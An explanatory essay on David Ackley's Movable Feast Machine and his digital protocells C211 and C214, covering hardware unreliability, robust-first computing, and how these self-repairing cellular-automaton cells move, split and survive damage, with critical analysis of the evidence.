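# David Ackley's digital protocells C211 and C214

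## The Movable Feast Machine and the case for doing without reliable hardware

David Ackley is a computer scientist, retired from the University of New Mexico, who works on artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software and other man-made systems. He presented two digital "protocells", C211 and C214. A protocell is a structure loosely modelled on a simple living cell and made of many small programs spread over a two-dimensional grid. Some programs make up the interior, or cytoplasm, and others form a membrane around it. Each program can read and change only its own surroundings. *Digital protocells with dynamic size, position, and topology* (Ackley 2018) introduced C211, which can move, change size, split and fuse. *Building a survivable protocell for a corrosive digital environment* (Ackley 2019) describes C214, a later design meant to survive in an environment designed to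 destroy parts of it.

Both cells run on the Movable Feast Machine (MFM), a computing model that allows for hardware failures. Almost all other software relies on the hardware working correctly. Ackley thinks such software will have to be replaced as computers grow, and the protocells are early attempts at a replacement.

### Why reliability runs out

Ackley calls the usual assumption hardware determinism. *Indefinite Scalability for Living Computation* (2016), a short paper for the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, defines it as a guarantee that the hardware will carry out the rules of logic flawlessly for as long as the program runs, or else crash the whole machine at once. Programmers with that guarantee can ignore hardware errors and concentrate on speed.

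The hardware's guarantee of reliability falls slightly short of 100%. Let p be the chance that one unit of hardware makes an undetected error in one step, and let N be the number of units times the number of steps each performs. The expected number of undetected errors is pN, and if errors are independent, the chance of having none is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN). Once N exceeds 1/p, we should expect undetected errors to reach the software.

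Suppose, to use invented numbers, that hardware makes one undetected error in 10^20 unit-steps. A machine that performs 10^18 unit-steps a second then errs about once every 100 seconds, and a machine a thousand times larger errs ten times a second. Better parts help, but only up to a given machine size. For a 99% chance of an error-free day, the smaller machine needs parts that err about once in 10^25 unit-steps, and the larger one needs parts a thousand times better again. Designers can always specify good enough hardware if they know the largest computation in advance, but not if they mean the machine to keep growing.

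The arithmetic is hard to fault, but how much it matters in practice depends on what extra reliability costs and how many errors go undetected. Moreno and Ofria (2022), in *Best-Effort Communication Improves Performance and Scales Robustly on Conventional Hardware*, describe the most worrying kind, the "soft error", in which something like a cosmic ray corrupts data in memory and can leave a wrong result with no other trace. The risk is negligible for most single-processor programs but not for very large systems. Error-correcting codes and duplicated components reduce it but add expense.

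That overhead may be small. Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, but Verify*, point out that parity bits and checksums detect digital errors with little computation, so a program can discard corrupted data and treat it as lost. They were simulating evolution on a Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine, a single chip with some 880,000 processors, when in early 2026 it began to corrupt data on its way out of one stretch of one row. About 5% of the 32-bit words from that stretch contained flipped bits, which spoiled 0.03% of the digital genomes they were collecting. Parity checks confirmed that the simulation on the chip was sound, so they excluded the bad data and carried on for the two months that the chip remained in service. Large hardware does go wrong in the way Ackley describes, but here a simple check was enough. His argument requires that errors get past practical checks often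 enough to matter, and he gives no measured rate for such errors.

Determinism also causes problems on machines well short of the size at which soft errors become critical. Many programs on large clusters work in rounds, and every processor waits at the end of each round for the slowest one. The more processors there are, the longer the wait is likely to be. Moreno and Ofria trace many present scaling problems to this waiting. The standard way to handle crashes is to save the state of the whole machine at intervals and roll back after a failure, but on a large enough machine the recovery could take longer than the average time between failures. So even someone who thinks undetected errors are manageable has good reason to loosen determinism.

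Ackley also argues that determinism is bad for security because it encourages fragile software and makes it perfectly predictable to an attacker. He presents this as a consequence of the design, not as something he has measured. He forecasts the end of reliable hardware, but notes that John von Neumann predicted in 1951 that it would soon give way and that it remains virtually unchallenged.

### Indefinite scalability, best effort, robustness first

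Ackley's alternative rests on three ideas that are easy to run together.

Indefinite scalability requires that a computer's design let the machine expand to any size without re-engineering. The owner may run out of money, space, power or cooling, but must never hit a limit in the design itself. High Scalability's *Pursue robust indefinite scalability with the Movable Feast Machine* quotes an example from the 2011 paper in which Ackley and Daniel Cannon proposed the idea. A sorting program for a 32-bit machine works for billions of numbers, then runs out of memory addresses, and somebody has to rewrite it. Even the Internet fails the test, because its newest addressing scheme has a finite number of addresses, about 10^38. Ackley refuses on principle to accept that such a number is big enough. He argues that a finite stock of unique names causes other problems long before it runs out, such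 as the need for a central authority to hand out the names and the chance for impostors to fake them.

In best-effort computing, hardware and software share responsibility for getting results right. In Ackley's account, printed in Wright's *Great Innovative Idea* (2016), the hardware is meant to get everything right but comes with no guarantee, so the software has to help, for instance by checking its own work when time allows. This is a looser aim than fault tolerance, which tries to raise the chance of reaching the one correct output. The designer of a best-effort system accepts that an output may be wrong, but cares about how wrong it is.

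Robust-first computing is Ackley's rule that programmers should put robustness ahead of correctness and efficiency. Conventional practice puts correctness first, efficiency second and robustness a distant third. His favourite illustration is sorting a pack of cards when 10% of the comparisons between cards give the wrong answer. He retells it in *The Path to Best Effort* (2018), a fictional conference paper from 2039 that he wrote under the name Vaughn Joy Mannon. Quicksort and merge sort, the efficient methods, leave many cards far from their proper places. Bubble sort, which students are taught to avoid, does much better. It rechecks pairs it has already compared and moves a card only one place at a time, so a single bad comparison does little harm and a later comparison may correct the error.

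Ackley considers the obvious objection that one could keep the efficient method and repeat each comparison. If failures are independent, a majority vote over seven tries cuts the error rate from 10% to about 0.3%. Ackley replies that independence isn't guaranteed, and a faulty comparator might be wrong in the same way all seven times. That is fair, but it's a problem for bubble sort too, since no amount of rechecking can correct a comparator that always misjudges the same two cards. The example shows that inefficiency can make a program more robust, but not that the efficient program with some checking is a worse choice.

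A programmer can write robust-first software for an ordinary laptop, and a cluster of fixed size can run best-effort programs. But if Ackley is right about errors, an indefinitely scalable machine needs software that is both robust-first and best-effort.

### How the machine works

The MFM is a kind of cellular automaton, a grid of sites that each change state by a rule based only on nearby sites. Unlike textbook cellular automata, it does not update every site at the same moment or guarantee that updates are free of errors. In *A Movable Architecture for Robust Spatial Computing*, Ackley, Cannon and Williams (2013) compare it to an object-oriented, asynchronous cellular automaton and argue that robustness has to "climb the computational stack" towards the user when hardware no longer supplies it.

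The machine's hardware consists of tiles, small conventional computers that each have their own processor and memory. All tiles run the same control program, and each connects only to its immediate neighbours. Each tile uses part of its memory to hold a patch of the grid, so adding tiles enlarges the grid. Hurst (2021), in *Why we might transform computers into "tiles"*, describes working prototypes as small flat boxes with connectors on four sides, but Ackley's early work on the machine was mostly in simulation.

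Each site on the grid holds one atom, a bit pattern of fixed size. Some of the bits give the atom's type, which Ackley calls its element, and the element determines the program that runs. Computation proceeds by events. A tile picks one of its sites at random. The site and a small neighbourhood around it form the event window, which is everything the event may read or change. If the window is close enough to the edge to affect sites that an adjacent tile also keeps a copy of, the tile must first obtain a lock, so that two tiles do not alter the same sites at once. The tile looks up the element of the atom in the centre, runs that element's program on the window, and picks another site.

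No clock coordinates any of this, and no tile waits for the others to finish a round. Time is therefore measured in average events per site (AEPS). After 100 AEPS, each site has been at the centre of 100 events on average, though individual sites can be far from that average. If sites are chosen purely at random, about 37% will have had no event after one AEPS, so no program can rely on its neighbours having had a turn.

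The event window contains thousands of bits, which is small for ordinary programming but huge for a cellular automaton. A traditional automaton stores its rule as a table with an entry for every possible neighbourhood. Nine sites with two states each need 512 entries, while a window of 1,000 bits would need about 10^301. Elements therefore carry ordinary sequential code, which programmers write in ulam, a language that Ackley and E. S. Ackley introduced in *Artificial life programming in the robust-first attractor* (2015). During an event, the code behaves much like any other program, with the window as its memory. It cannot reach anything outside the window, and nothing guarantees what the window will contain at the next event.

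The simplest interesting element is one that Ackley calls the Fork Bomb. Apart from some labels, its whole behaviour is one line:

`ew[1] = ew[0];`

Here `ew` is the event window, `ew[0]` is its centre site and `ew[1]` is an adjacent one. A setting in the element's header randomises the direction at each event. The line copies the centre atom into the adjacent site, replacing whatever was there. One Fork Bomb on an empty grid becomes two, then a patch that spreads from its edges until it fills the space and erases everything in it. No operating system will stop it, so anything a programmer wants to keep in the MFM has to maintain itself through its own behaviour.

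### Growth and repair

The Demon Horde Sort, an early program for the machine, moves numbers across the grid from right to left while small mobile atoms push large values towards the bottom and small ones towards the top. New numbers keep arriving at unpredictable moments, so there is no single correct output, and the program keeps improving the order. In *The Path to Best Effort*, Ackley cites a 2013 video in which the program recovered from a blackout of two thirds of the grid. He says its great flaw is that the columns of atoms that feed numbers in and take them out repair themselves by growing until they reach the edge of the grid. He calls these columns cancerous, and any other program above or below would be in their way. Much of the later work went into membranes, which let a program grow and heal inside a boundary.

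Ackley later showed repair inside such a boundary. His 2016 paper describes a toy data switch, which sends each incoming packet to one of four ports. The switch grows from a single atom, whose descendants build a box, line it with inert walls that contain the ports, and lay out a sparse grid of routing atoms inside. The routing atoms detect nearby ports and pass the information from neighbour to neighbour, known as gossip, until gradients form that guide each packet to its port. After 1,000 AEPS the switch was complete but had a backlog of packets, and by 2,000 it ran smoothly. At 2,500 Ackley reset three of the four simulated tiles beneath it. The switch began to rebuild at once, and by 3,000 it was almost healed.

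Losing three quarters of its hardware would stop any ordinary program. The switch recovers without a special routine, because the behaviour that built it also rebuilds it. But the evidence is a series of snapshots from one simulation. Ackley doesn't report repeated trials, the number of lost packets or the level of damage that would destroy the switch. The damage also happened only once, so the surviving parts could rebuild without further damage.

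### Long links or neighbours only

Sympathetic researchers disagree with Ackley about how to build very large machines. When he presented the MFM at a 2011 workshop on operating systems, he said it gives up unique names for nodes, synchronised clocks, and communication overhead that grows only logarithmically with the machine's size. Akoush, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2011) also record the criticism that the hardware would be too expensive for the computing it delivers, in *13th Workshop on Hot Topics in Operating Systems (HotOS XIII)*. When asked whether anyone could quantify the error in the machine's output, Ackley conceded that this was a hard problem.

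Moreno and Ofria, who study digital evolution, want to restore logarithmic communication. In *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) they argue for "practical scalability", meaning designs that make good use of the clusters people can already buy, which have hierarchies of long-range links. In a square sheet of a million tiles with only local links, a message between two random tiles needs about 670 hops; a good hierarchy may reduce that to a few dozen. Moreno and Ofria expect this to matter because ecosystems, gene networks and brains all have short paths between distant parts, and lifelike software may too. They also cite neural networks, which took off once researchers adapted them to commercial graphics chips, before specialised hardware existed for them. They admit that present clusters lack fault tolerance and cannot grow without limit. Their own analysis is mixed, because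 for some favourable layouts on two- and three-dimensional grids, long links bring no guaranteed improvement in how the number of hops grows.

Ackley excludes such designs because signals cannot travel faster than light. The longest link in a hierarchy has to span the machine, so its delay cannot stay fixed as the machine grows. A design that depends on a fixed delay will fail at some size, however well it works in smaller machines. Long links are still possible if their delay is allowed to grow, but a message that crosses only a few links may still take a long time to arrive.

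In today's machines, distance causes little of the communication delay. At the same 2011 workshop, Stephen Rumble estimated that it accounted for less than 2 microseconds of the 300 to 500 that a message and its reply took in a data centre; switches, network cards and software took nearly all the rest. Moreno and Ofria's position is therefore the better one for someone who wants a bigger simulation next year. But Ackley is asking which designs will never have to be thrown away, so he is right to ignore what is good enough today.

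Moreno and colleagues have since tested the practical route by letting the processors of an ordinary cluster run without waiting for one another and drop messages when buffers filled. At 64 processes, an evolution simulation kept 92% of its single-process efficiency, compared with 47% with synchronised rounds. In a separate test with 256 processes, one bad machine caused extreme delays around it but didn't change typical performance. This approach departs much less from determinism than Ackley's, because the programs still rely on any message that arrives being intact.

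On the wafer-scale chip, however, family lines of simulated organisms kept drifting from the bottom to the top. The chip's processors communicate directly only with their neighbours, much as MFM tiles do, and a slight imbalance in the timing-dependent migration between them had biased the evolutionary history. The researchers found the problem only because they had plotted where related organisms lived.

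## C211 (2018): a cell that moves, changes size, splits and fuses

A single atom can easily move across the MFM's grid. Its program checks that an adjacent site is empty, copies the atom there and clears the old site, all in one event. A group of atoms can move the same way if the whole group and the sites it is moving into fit inside the event window. C211 is Ackley's solution for moving larger groups.

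In *crash-causing compute shader* (code that runs a machine of this kind on a graphics card), the programmer antonthefirst sets the window at 41 sites, covering all those within four horizontal or vertical steps of the centre. With this window, the largest solid square that can shift by one site in a single event is four atoms by four.

A bigger object has to move in pieces. Events come in random order, so one part may move before the part beside it, leaving the object out of shape until the rest catches up. If a designer knows the exact shape in advance, each atom can store its coordinates within the object, and its program can check whether the right neighbours are in the right places. Ackley wanted to handle the harder case, in which the designer does not fully know beforehand what the object will be like or how it will behave. Stored coordinates are not much help in that case because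 they go out of date whenever the object grows or changes shape.

In 2013, Ackley and colleagues simulated movable "membrane" rings to keep one region of the grid separate from another. C211 also has a membrane, but adds a cytoplasm that coordinates what the cell does.

### A cytoplasm that runs on gossip

The cytoplasm is amorphous, so no atom in it has an assigned place, and its density varies. Both properties suit a machine that may lose atoms at any time. If an atom disappears, no particular atom has to replace it. Empty sites also give the remaining atoms room to move, whereas in a solid block only the atoms at the edge could move.

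C211's cytoplasm uses gossip to coordinate operations such as movement. As an invented example, suppose each atom stores a direction of travel and a number showing how recent that direction is. At each event, the atom's program compares these with the values in nearby cytoplasm atoms and copies the most recent direction. A new direction that starts in one atom then spreads through the whole cell. No single atom controls the movement, and the direction is not lost if a few atoms are destroyed, because the others have copies.

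Gossip takes time, however, because an event can carry information at most eight sites, from one edge of the window to the other. Crossing a cell 40 sites wide takes at least five events in the right order, and usually more because the order is random. Meanwhile, the front of the cell may be following a new direction while the back follows the old one. If the direction changed faster than the information could spread, the cell would never settle on one.

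Gossip protects information from loss by keeping many copies, but it can also spread mistakes. In the invented scheme, if a hardware error gave one atom a falsely high number, that atom's direction would count as new and spread through the entire cell. Correct updates with lower numbers could not replace it. A robust version would need some protection, such as making old directions expire.

When C211 moves, gossip coordinates the move inside the cell. The membrane adapts to what the cytoplasm does, so it does not need its own copy of the plan.

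### Rules as pictures

Ackley built C211 in SPLAT, a new "little language" whose name is short for "Spatial Programming Language, ASCII Text" (*Repository for programming language SPLAT*). SPLAT extends ulam with rules that a programmer draws with keyboard characters, showing a patch of the grid before and after a change.

A toy example comes from TodePond, in *SpaceTode*, a language heavily inspired by SPLAT. This rule makes a grain of sand fall:

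```
@ => _
_    @
```

`@` is the sand atom and `_` is an empty site. If the site below the sand is empty, the two swap places. Otherwise the pattern does not match and the rule does nothing.

The Fork Bomb from the previous section is just as short in this style. antonthefirst writes it as `@. -> @@`, where the dot matches any site, empty or occupied. Replacing the dot with an underscore gives `@_ -> @@`, which lets the atom copy itself only into empty space. The rule `@_ -> _@` makes an atom wander, because the program randomly turns or flips the picture before each event.

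antonthefirst's program processes each pictured rule in four stages. It first tests every site in the pattern against the condition for its symbol, and rejects the rule if any site fails. If several sites share a symbol, it then chooses one by a random draw. Next it checks that each symbol received enough votes in the draw, and finally it makes the changes shown on the right. The programmer can add ordinary code to a stage, for example to define a symbol that matches anything except a certain type of atom. The program tries an element's rules in order and stops at the first one that applies.

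One of antonthefirst's membrane rules takes two lines to draw as a picture and expands into about 90 lines of code. Pictures also make it easier to check by eye what change a rule makes, but a programmer still has to work out what thousands of such changes will do together.

### A membrane without memory

C211's membrane is a "bilayer" whose two layers are not interchangeable. It provides what Ackley calls "some environmental isolation". Its atoms store no state, so each atom's behaviour depends only on its type and its current surroundings.

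This is a form of stigmergy, a term the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced in 1959 for the way social insects coordinate through what they are building. The Max Planck Society's *What termites and cells have in common* describes how termites leave a scent on the grains of sand they carry. The scent makes other termites more likely to drop their grains there, so small heaps grow into regular pillars without any termite having a plan. In C211's membrane, the arrangement of atoms has the same role as the scented sand.

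A simpler membrane in antonthefirst's code gives an idea of how this can work. It is an illustration and not C211's own program. It begins with one seed atom in an empty patch five sites wide and five high. In a single event, the seed turns the patch into a tiny cell:

```
ooooo
oiiio
oicio
oiiio
ooooo
```

The `c` is the cell's content, `i` is the inner membrane and `o` is the outer membrane. Three rules then maintain the outer layer. The first, "Square off", fills gaps:

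```
i_    .@
i@ -> ..
```

Here `@` is an outer-membrane atom, and a dot on the right means the site stays as it is. The atom copies itself into the next site along if that site is empty and both sites have inner membrane beside them. "Die off" deletes an outer atom that has no inner membrane among its eight neighbours. "Turn in" converts an outer atom into an inner one if all eight neighbours are inner membrane.

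If something destroys the outer atom in the middle of one side, either of the outer atoms next to the gap can replace it, and no atom has to store a record of what was there. At each event, the program picks one of eight orientations for the picture. Only one fits, so each neighbour has a one-in-eight chance per event of filling the gap. With two neighbours, the gap should close after about four AEPS on average.

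A missing corner never grows back, though, because "Square off" requires inner membrane directly beside the gap, and a corner touches the inner layer only diagonally.

The rules do worse if the cell moves. Suppose its content and inner membrane shift one site to the right, overwriting the outer membrane on that side. "Die off" removes the old left-hand wall, as it should. But "Square off" can extend a wall only in a straight line, not around a corner, so it builds no new wall on the left or right, and the cell is left with an outer membrane only along its top and bottom. C211's membrane follows a moving interior, so it needs rules that cover more cases.

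The rules need some local way to tell the inside of the cell from the outside. Letting every inner atom place an outer atom on any empty site next to it would rebuild the missing walls, but it would also start building outer membrane inside the cell, because the cytoplasm in a cell like C211 contains empty sites too. With two different layers, their order shows which way is in, at least where both are intact, whereas a single layer looks the same from both sides. Where the outer layer is missing, a rule could look for cytoplasm on one side of the inner layer, but this would be less reliable where the cytoplasm is thin.

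Doing without memory is an advantage on unreliable hardware, because a stateless atom cannot have a wrong count, an old instruction or a false record of its position. It can only be the wrong type or in the wrong place, and suitable rules can detect both from the surroundings. But situations that call for different responses have to look different within the window. If a gap caused by damage looks like one that the cell opens as part of its normal behavior, a stateless membrane has to treat them alike.

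### Splitting and fusion

Splitting and fusion change a cell's topology, here meaning the number of separate pieces and whether any of them has a hole. Topology is a property of the whole cell, which no atom has access to. Even so, Ackley needed very little code to allow these changes, which he attributes to the expressiveness of SPLAT.

When a cell splits, its membrane pinches together at a narrow neck until the walls meet, and the pieces of membrane on each side of the pinch join to close off two separate cells. When two cells fuse, their membranes meet and open into each other. Both events affect whole cells, but only the atoms around the point of contact have to change, so a rule that matches a small pattern can carry out either one. Everywhere else, the membrane still has cytoplasm on one side and the environment on the other.

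C211's membrane is stateless, which makes splitting much easier because its atoms have nothing to update. Suppose a membrane of 200 atoms numbered them in order around the cell, and the cell split at atoms 50 and 150. One new cell would have a run of numbers from the middle of the sequence, and the other would have both ends with a jump between them. Both would have to renumber their atoms before the numbers were useful again. If each atom stored the name of its cell instead, one of the two new cells would need a new name, and every atom in its membrane would have to receive it.

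The cytoplasm has state, but gossip still works after a split because it does not depend on a list of members. The atoms in each half can keep exchanging information with their remaining neighbours. Fusion is harder to handle because it may bring together two groups with different plans. Unless one plan displaces the other, the merged cell will pull in two directions.

Cells could also fuse when they should not. Membranes without stored names look alike, so a rule that checks only the membrane cannot distinguish another cell from a different part of the same one. A long cell that curled round and fused with its own far end would become a ring. Checking the cytoplasm on each side would not help in that case, because both sides belong to the same cell and may hold the same information.

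The small amount of code is good evidence that SPLAT suits this kind of problem, but weaker evidence of robustness, since a short rule can still fire at the wrong moment.

### Room for later programs

Ackley also considers it an advantage that much of C211's memory is empty. Each cytoplasm atom has dozens of unused bits, and the membrane stores only each atom's type. He says this leaves "vast tracts of pristine CA state space" (CA is cellular automaton) for later behaviour, whether engineered by people, discovered by evolution, or both.

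In antonthefirst's code, each atom has 96 bits. Of these, 16 give its type and 9 are for error correction, which leaves 71 for anything else. A stateless membrane atom uses none of the 71. A cytoplasm atom with even 24 spare bits could hold any of nearly 17 million values.

Moving and holding together don't use all of C211's bits. The spare bits are useful because C211 is more like a container for other programs than a finished application. A later programmer can use them to add a program to the cell that carries data or does a calculation, without having to redesign the cell first.

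The number of spare bits is a poor guide to how useful they will be, because a bit has no effect until some element's program reads it. The program belongs to the element and not to the individual atom, so random changes to unused bits cannot alter a cell's behaviour until someone writes rules that respond to them. For natural selection to act on the bits, cells would also need to pass them on to their descendants. If the membrane's spare bits held information, the membrane could store it wrongly and might have to repair it after a split.

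With C214, Ackley worked on several of C211's remaining weaknesses. C214 constructs itself, repairs itself better and has active defences, and its membrane had a median survival time more than ten times that of C211's. Ackley also replaced the amorphous cytoplasm with a grid-based one, to give later programs a more stable place to run. C211's loose interior had plenty of room for such programs, but its atoms had no fixed positions for them to rely on.

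## C214 (2019): a cell built to survive a destructive environment

Ackley presented C214 in July 2019 as a "next-generation self-constructing digital protocell". He built it to survive in surroundings that break it down, whereas he had built C211 to hold together while it moved and changed shape. A cell meant to hold other programs has to last, because any program inside it disappears when the cell falls apart.

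### The corrosive environment

Ackley describes these surroundings as "not literally malicious" but "well beyond merely non-deterministic". The MFM is non-deterministic even when every part works, because each tile picks its sites at random, so the same cell can develop differently each time it runs. Hardware errors can also change atoms without instructions from any program, but they are accidental, and rare on working equipment. The destruction in C214's environment is deliberate, but it is not aimed at the cell's weakest points, as an attack by someone who had studied the cell could be.

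A hypothetical membrane shows how much that last difference matters. Suppose it is a ring of 200 atoms, each destroyed once every 10,000 AEPS on average, and that it can replace one missing atom in about 4 AEPS but cannot replace two side by side. The ring loses an atom every 50 AEPS on average. The chance that one of that atom's two neighbours is also destroyed before the gap closes is about 1 in 1,250, so a fatal pair occurs after about 62,500 AEPS on average. An attacker who could store up the same amount of damage would need to destroy only two neighbouring atoms, and could kill the cell after 100 AEPS.

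Survival in the corrosive environment is therefore poor evidence that a cell would survive an attack. The two problems overlap, though. Polly (2024), in an online discussion among programmers, noticed that Ackley and the security researcher Thomas Dullien both worry about a single flipped bit. Ackley had said in a talk that one flip can destroy a lot of software. Dullien's paper "Weird Machines, Exploitability, and Provable Unexploitability" models an attack as such a flip and proves that one small program keeps its security guarantees despite the corrupted memory. Such a proof covers the worst flip the model allows, whereas Ackley's result concerns how long a typical C214 membrane lasts under repeated damage.

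Ackley looks for ways to cope with such conditions in living things, which have never had reliable parts and manage variability at every level of their organisation. Testing with heavy damage also makes practical sense, because a small simulation might never have a real hardware error.

But a cell's lifetime in a harsh test does not easily predict its lifetime in milder conditions, because the relationship between damage and lifetime depends on the cell's weak point. In the invented membrane, doubling the rate of damage cuts the average lifetime to a quarter, because hits come twice as often and each is twice as likely to land beside an open gap. If damage were a thousand times rarer, the average lifetime would be about a million times longer.

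### Construction, repair and defence

C214's ability to build itself is useful even before anything damages the cell, because a single event, with its window of 41 sites, cannot lay out a large cell. The toy cell in antonthefirst's code is only five sites wide, so one event can lay it out, but a square seven sites wide has 49 sites. For a larger cell, either something outside the grid must put all the atoms in place, which is easy in a simulator, or the cell must build itself over many events.

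In a destructive environment, parts of the cell may vanish before the rest is finished. A builder that follows a fixed list of steps can get stuck if the result of an earlier step disappears. Rules that check what is present and add what is missing can continue despite such losses and can also repair the finished cell, as such rules did in Ackley's data switch. Self-construction is a more modest ability than reproduction because a cell can grow from a seed without making another.

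C214's improved self-repair deals with damage that has already reached the cell. One possible improvement is faster repair. If gaps in the invented membrane closed in 2 AEPS instead of 4, the average lifetime would double, because a second hit would have half as long to land beside the first. A rule that could also close two-atom gaps would help far more, since it would take three adjacent losses to kill the cell. The worst case is a gap that no rule can close, such as the corner that antonthefirst's membrane cannot regrow, which stays missing however fast the other repairs are.

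The "active defenses in depth" are meant to limit how much damage gets that far. Defence in depth is a military and security term for having several lines of defence, so that a breach of one is not fatal. An active defence acts against a threat instead of only standing in its way. If two layers each stop 90% of threats, only 1% get past both when the layers fail independently, but 10% do when they fail against the same threats, which is no better than having one layer.

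Active defences can also harm the cell they protect. A defending atom's program can use only the contents of its event window. If it removes anything that looks foreign, an error that changes the type of a healthy atom could lead it to attack its own cell. A more aggressive defence would catch more threats but would also make such mistakes more damaging.

Ackley credits the longer life of C214's membrane to repair and defence together. Neither needs to have improved enormously. In the invented membrane, defences that stopped half the hits would quadruple the average lifetime. If gaps also closed two and a half times as fast, the average lifetime would be ten times as long. Running C214 with repair switched off, and then with defence switched off instead, would show how much each contributes.

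### A more regular interior

The new cytoplasm is mainly for what people might later put inside the cell, and has less to do with surviving damage. C211's interior was a loose crowd of atoms. This looseness suits gossip, because a message can take any route, but it makes it hard to build anything with a definite layout. If atoms fill half the sites at random, the chance that ten particular sites in a row are all occupied is 1 in 1,024, so a programmer cannot count on finding even a short straight wire.

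C214 has a grid-based cytoplasm instead. If atoms sit at regular intervals, such as every third site in each direction, an atom's program can find its neighbours at fixed positions in its window. It can then take input from one neighbour and send output to another. The data switch used a sparse grid of routing atoms in much the same way.

A regular arrangement also makes some damage easier to spot, because an empty site where the grid should have an atom is a fault, whereas an empty site in a loose cytoplasm may be normal. The surrounding atoms can fill a missing atom's site in the grid without storing a plan of the whole cell.

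The drawback of a grid is that its atoms have to move in step. A loose group can move a few atoms at a time, but a grid that does this is out of line until the last atoms catch up. The grid also makes fusion harder. If two cells with the same three-site spacing meet at random, their grids have only a one in nine chance of lining up. Otherwise, some atoms have to move, or the merged cell has a seam down the middle.

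Ackley says only that the grid stands "to offer a more stable environment" for later layers of the "living computation stack". In an ordinary computer, the stack is the series of layers from the hardware up to the applications, and each layer relies on the one below. In Ackley's version, every layer has to manage some of the variability itself. The survival result concerns the membrane, so it doesn't show whether the grid gives those later layers the stability they need.

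Ackley also highlights some "basic cellular software engineering techniques". A project like this needs them because a bug may appear only when two particular elements come within the same window, perhaps after thousands of AEPS. Ten elements can form 45 different pairs, and twenty can form 190. Reusable parts would also spare programmers from writing repair and security features from scratch. Without components that others have tested for years, robust-first software may be less reliable than the conventional software it replaces.

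### The tenfold result

C214's membrane had a median survival time more than ten times that of C211's. The median is the time by which half the membranes have failed. It suits this kind of experiment because a few exceptionally long-lived cells cannot distort it, and because an experimenter can stop once half the cells have died instead of waiting for the last one, as an average would require.

Ackley's abstract gives only the ratio of the two membranes' median lifetimes, not how long either lasts. If C211's median lifetime were 1,000 AEPS, C214's would be more than 10,000. That would usually be enough time to finish a program that needs 1,000 AEPS, but almost never one that needs a million.

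The median also leaves out how failures are spread over time. For example, if each membrane's chance of failing stayed constant as it aged, and C214's median were exactly ten times C211's, the C211 population would have halved ten times by the time half the C214 membranes had failed. Only 2^−10 of the C211 membranes, or about 0.1%, would remain.

Other assumptions fit the same two medians. For example, the share of membranes still alive at time t could be 2^(−(t/m)^k), where m is the median and k sets how risk changes with age. If k is 1, the risk is constant, as above. If k is less than 1, young cells are in the most danger, which could happen if a cell is vulnerable while it builds itself. If k is greater than 1, risk grows with age, as it would if damage accumulated.

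| Assumed risk | C211 membranes left when half of C214's remain | C214 membranes already lost when half of C211's remain |
|---|---|---|
| Falls with age (k = 1/2) | 11% | 20% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 0.1% | 7% |
| Rises with age (k = 2) | practically none | 0.7% |

The right-hand column may matter more than the median to someone who wants to run a program in C214. If the risk of failure falls with age, a fifth of the new membranes fail within the old cell's median lifetime.

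The precision of the measured factor depends on the number of runs. If the risk of failure is constant over time, a measured ratio of ten from ten runs of each cell would be compatible with a true ratio of anywhere from about 3 to 35. With a hundred runs of each, the range would be about 7 to 15. Even a small experiment could therefore show convincingly that C214's membrane lasts longer, but it would leave a lot of doubt about how much longer.

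A membrane can stay whole around a cytoplasm that has lost its information, and a program needs both. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that C211's membrane and contents each had a median survival of 1,000 AEPS at constant risk, and that either failure would end the program. The program's median survival would be 500 AEPS. Improving only the membrane's survival tenfold would raise it to about 910, less than double. The membrane was a reasonable place to start because it protects everything else, but its survival is only an upper limit on how long the cell stays intact.

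The comparison with C211 has a similar problem. Ackley did not build C211 mainly to survive damage, so C214 should do better in a test of survival. The comparison shows that he made progress, but not how C214 compares with a simpler structure, such as a solid block of atoms that copy themselves into any gap. A fair test would give C214 and the simpler structure the same space and the same damage.

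Ackley designed both the cell and the environment, so he may have strengthened C214 specifically against the damage he had chosen. This could happen even if he never tried to make the test easy. An engineer who repeatedly watches a cell die, finds the cause and changes a rule will eventually have a cell that suits the test. The invented membrane, developed this way, might become excellent at repairing scattered single losses but no better at surviving a blow that removes ten neighbouring atoms. Testing C214 in an environment that Ackley had not used during development would show how far the improvement carries over.

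Ackley's best answer is that he presents the work as "engineering development", which normally proceeds by finding failures and fixing them. He took the same view of biology in a 2016 piece for the Computing Community Consortium, which described reproduction, growth and healing as "engineering tools" rather than as models of any particular creature. By that standard, a long-lived membrane is useful whether or not it resembles a natural one. But an engineering tool also needs a specification, and in the same piece Ackley said he was working on formal ways to quantify correctness and to study robustness in both worst cases and average cases, the latter being what a median measures.

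Ackley doesn't claim that either protocell does useful computation. He calls C211's features only "potentially useful" and offers C214's cytoplasm as a place for future layers. The atoms in both cells run programs and exchange information, but this computation goes toward maintaining the cell. The older data switch delivered packets, so it came closer to an application, though a toy one.

### Tiles and replicators

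At about the same time, Ackley was trying to build hardware for the MFM. His 2016 paper had already shown prototype tiles from around 2009, and his later T2 Tile Project set out to build a new generation. In 2021, Hurst reported that people could plug tiles into a working group or pull them out while the rest kept running. No tile controlled the others. Hurst compared this to a data centre, where a technician can replace a failed server without stopping the service, and thought that tiles might bring the same benefit to people who can afford only a few small machines. Hurst's doubts were mostly about business, because the early web was also decentralised and a few large companies came to dominate it.

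*Dave Ackley's T2-Tile Project, First Thoughts* (2019) was written by a physicist who had wanted to build large arrays of simple, unsynchronised processors and was following the project with interest. T2 tiles are a compromise. They are more complex than the processors the physicist had in mind, and they run the MFM as software on ordinary processors, so they still depend on the kind of architecture that Ackley wants to escape. They still have some use as a test, because the group has no central clock or controller and real tiles can fail in ways that a simulation's author did not think of. But each tile still relies on its own hardware being reliable, so an error in the wrong place could crash it.

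Unlike scattered losses, a crashed or unplugged tile removes a whole patch of the grid at once. If a cell straddles two tiles, the surviving half may be able to rebuild, but if the cell fits entirely on the lost tile, no repair rule can save it. Ackley's demonstrations for the tiles are in a code repository called *These Are Not The Demos You Are Looking For*, which he describes as "permanently WORK-IN-PROGRESS". It is a record of development, so it is unlikely to contain a controlled survival test on real hardware.

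Making cells live longer is also not enough if the machine keeps growing. If a task needs 1,000 cells and each has the same constant risk of dying, the first loss comes on average 1,000 times sooner than it would for a single cell. If every cell lasts ten times longer, the machine can have ten times as many cells before losses are as frequent as before. To grow the machine further, the designer has to improve the cells again, which indefinite scalability is supposed to avoid.

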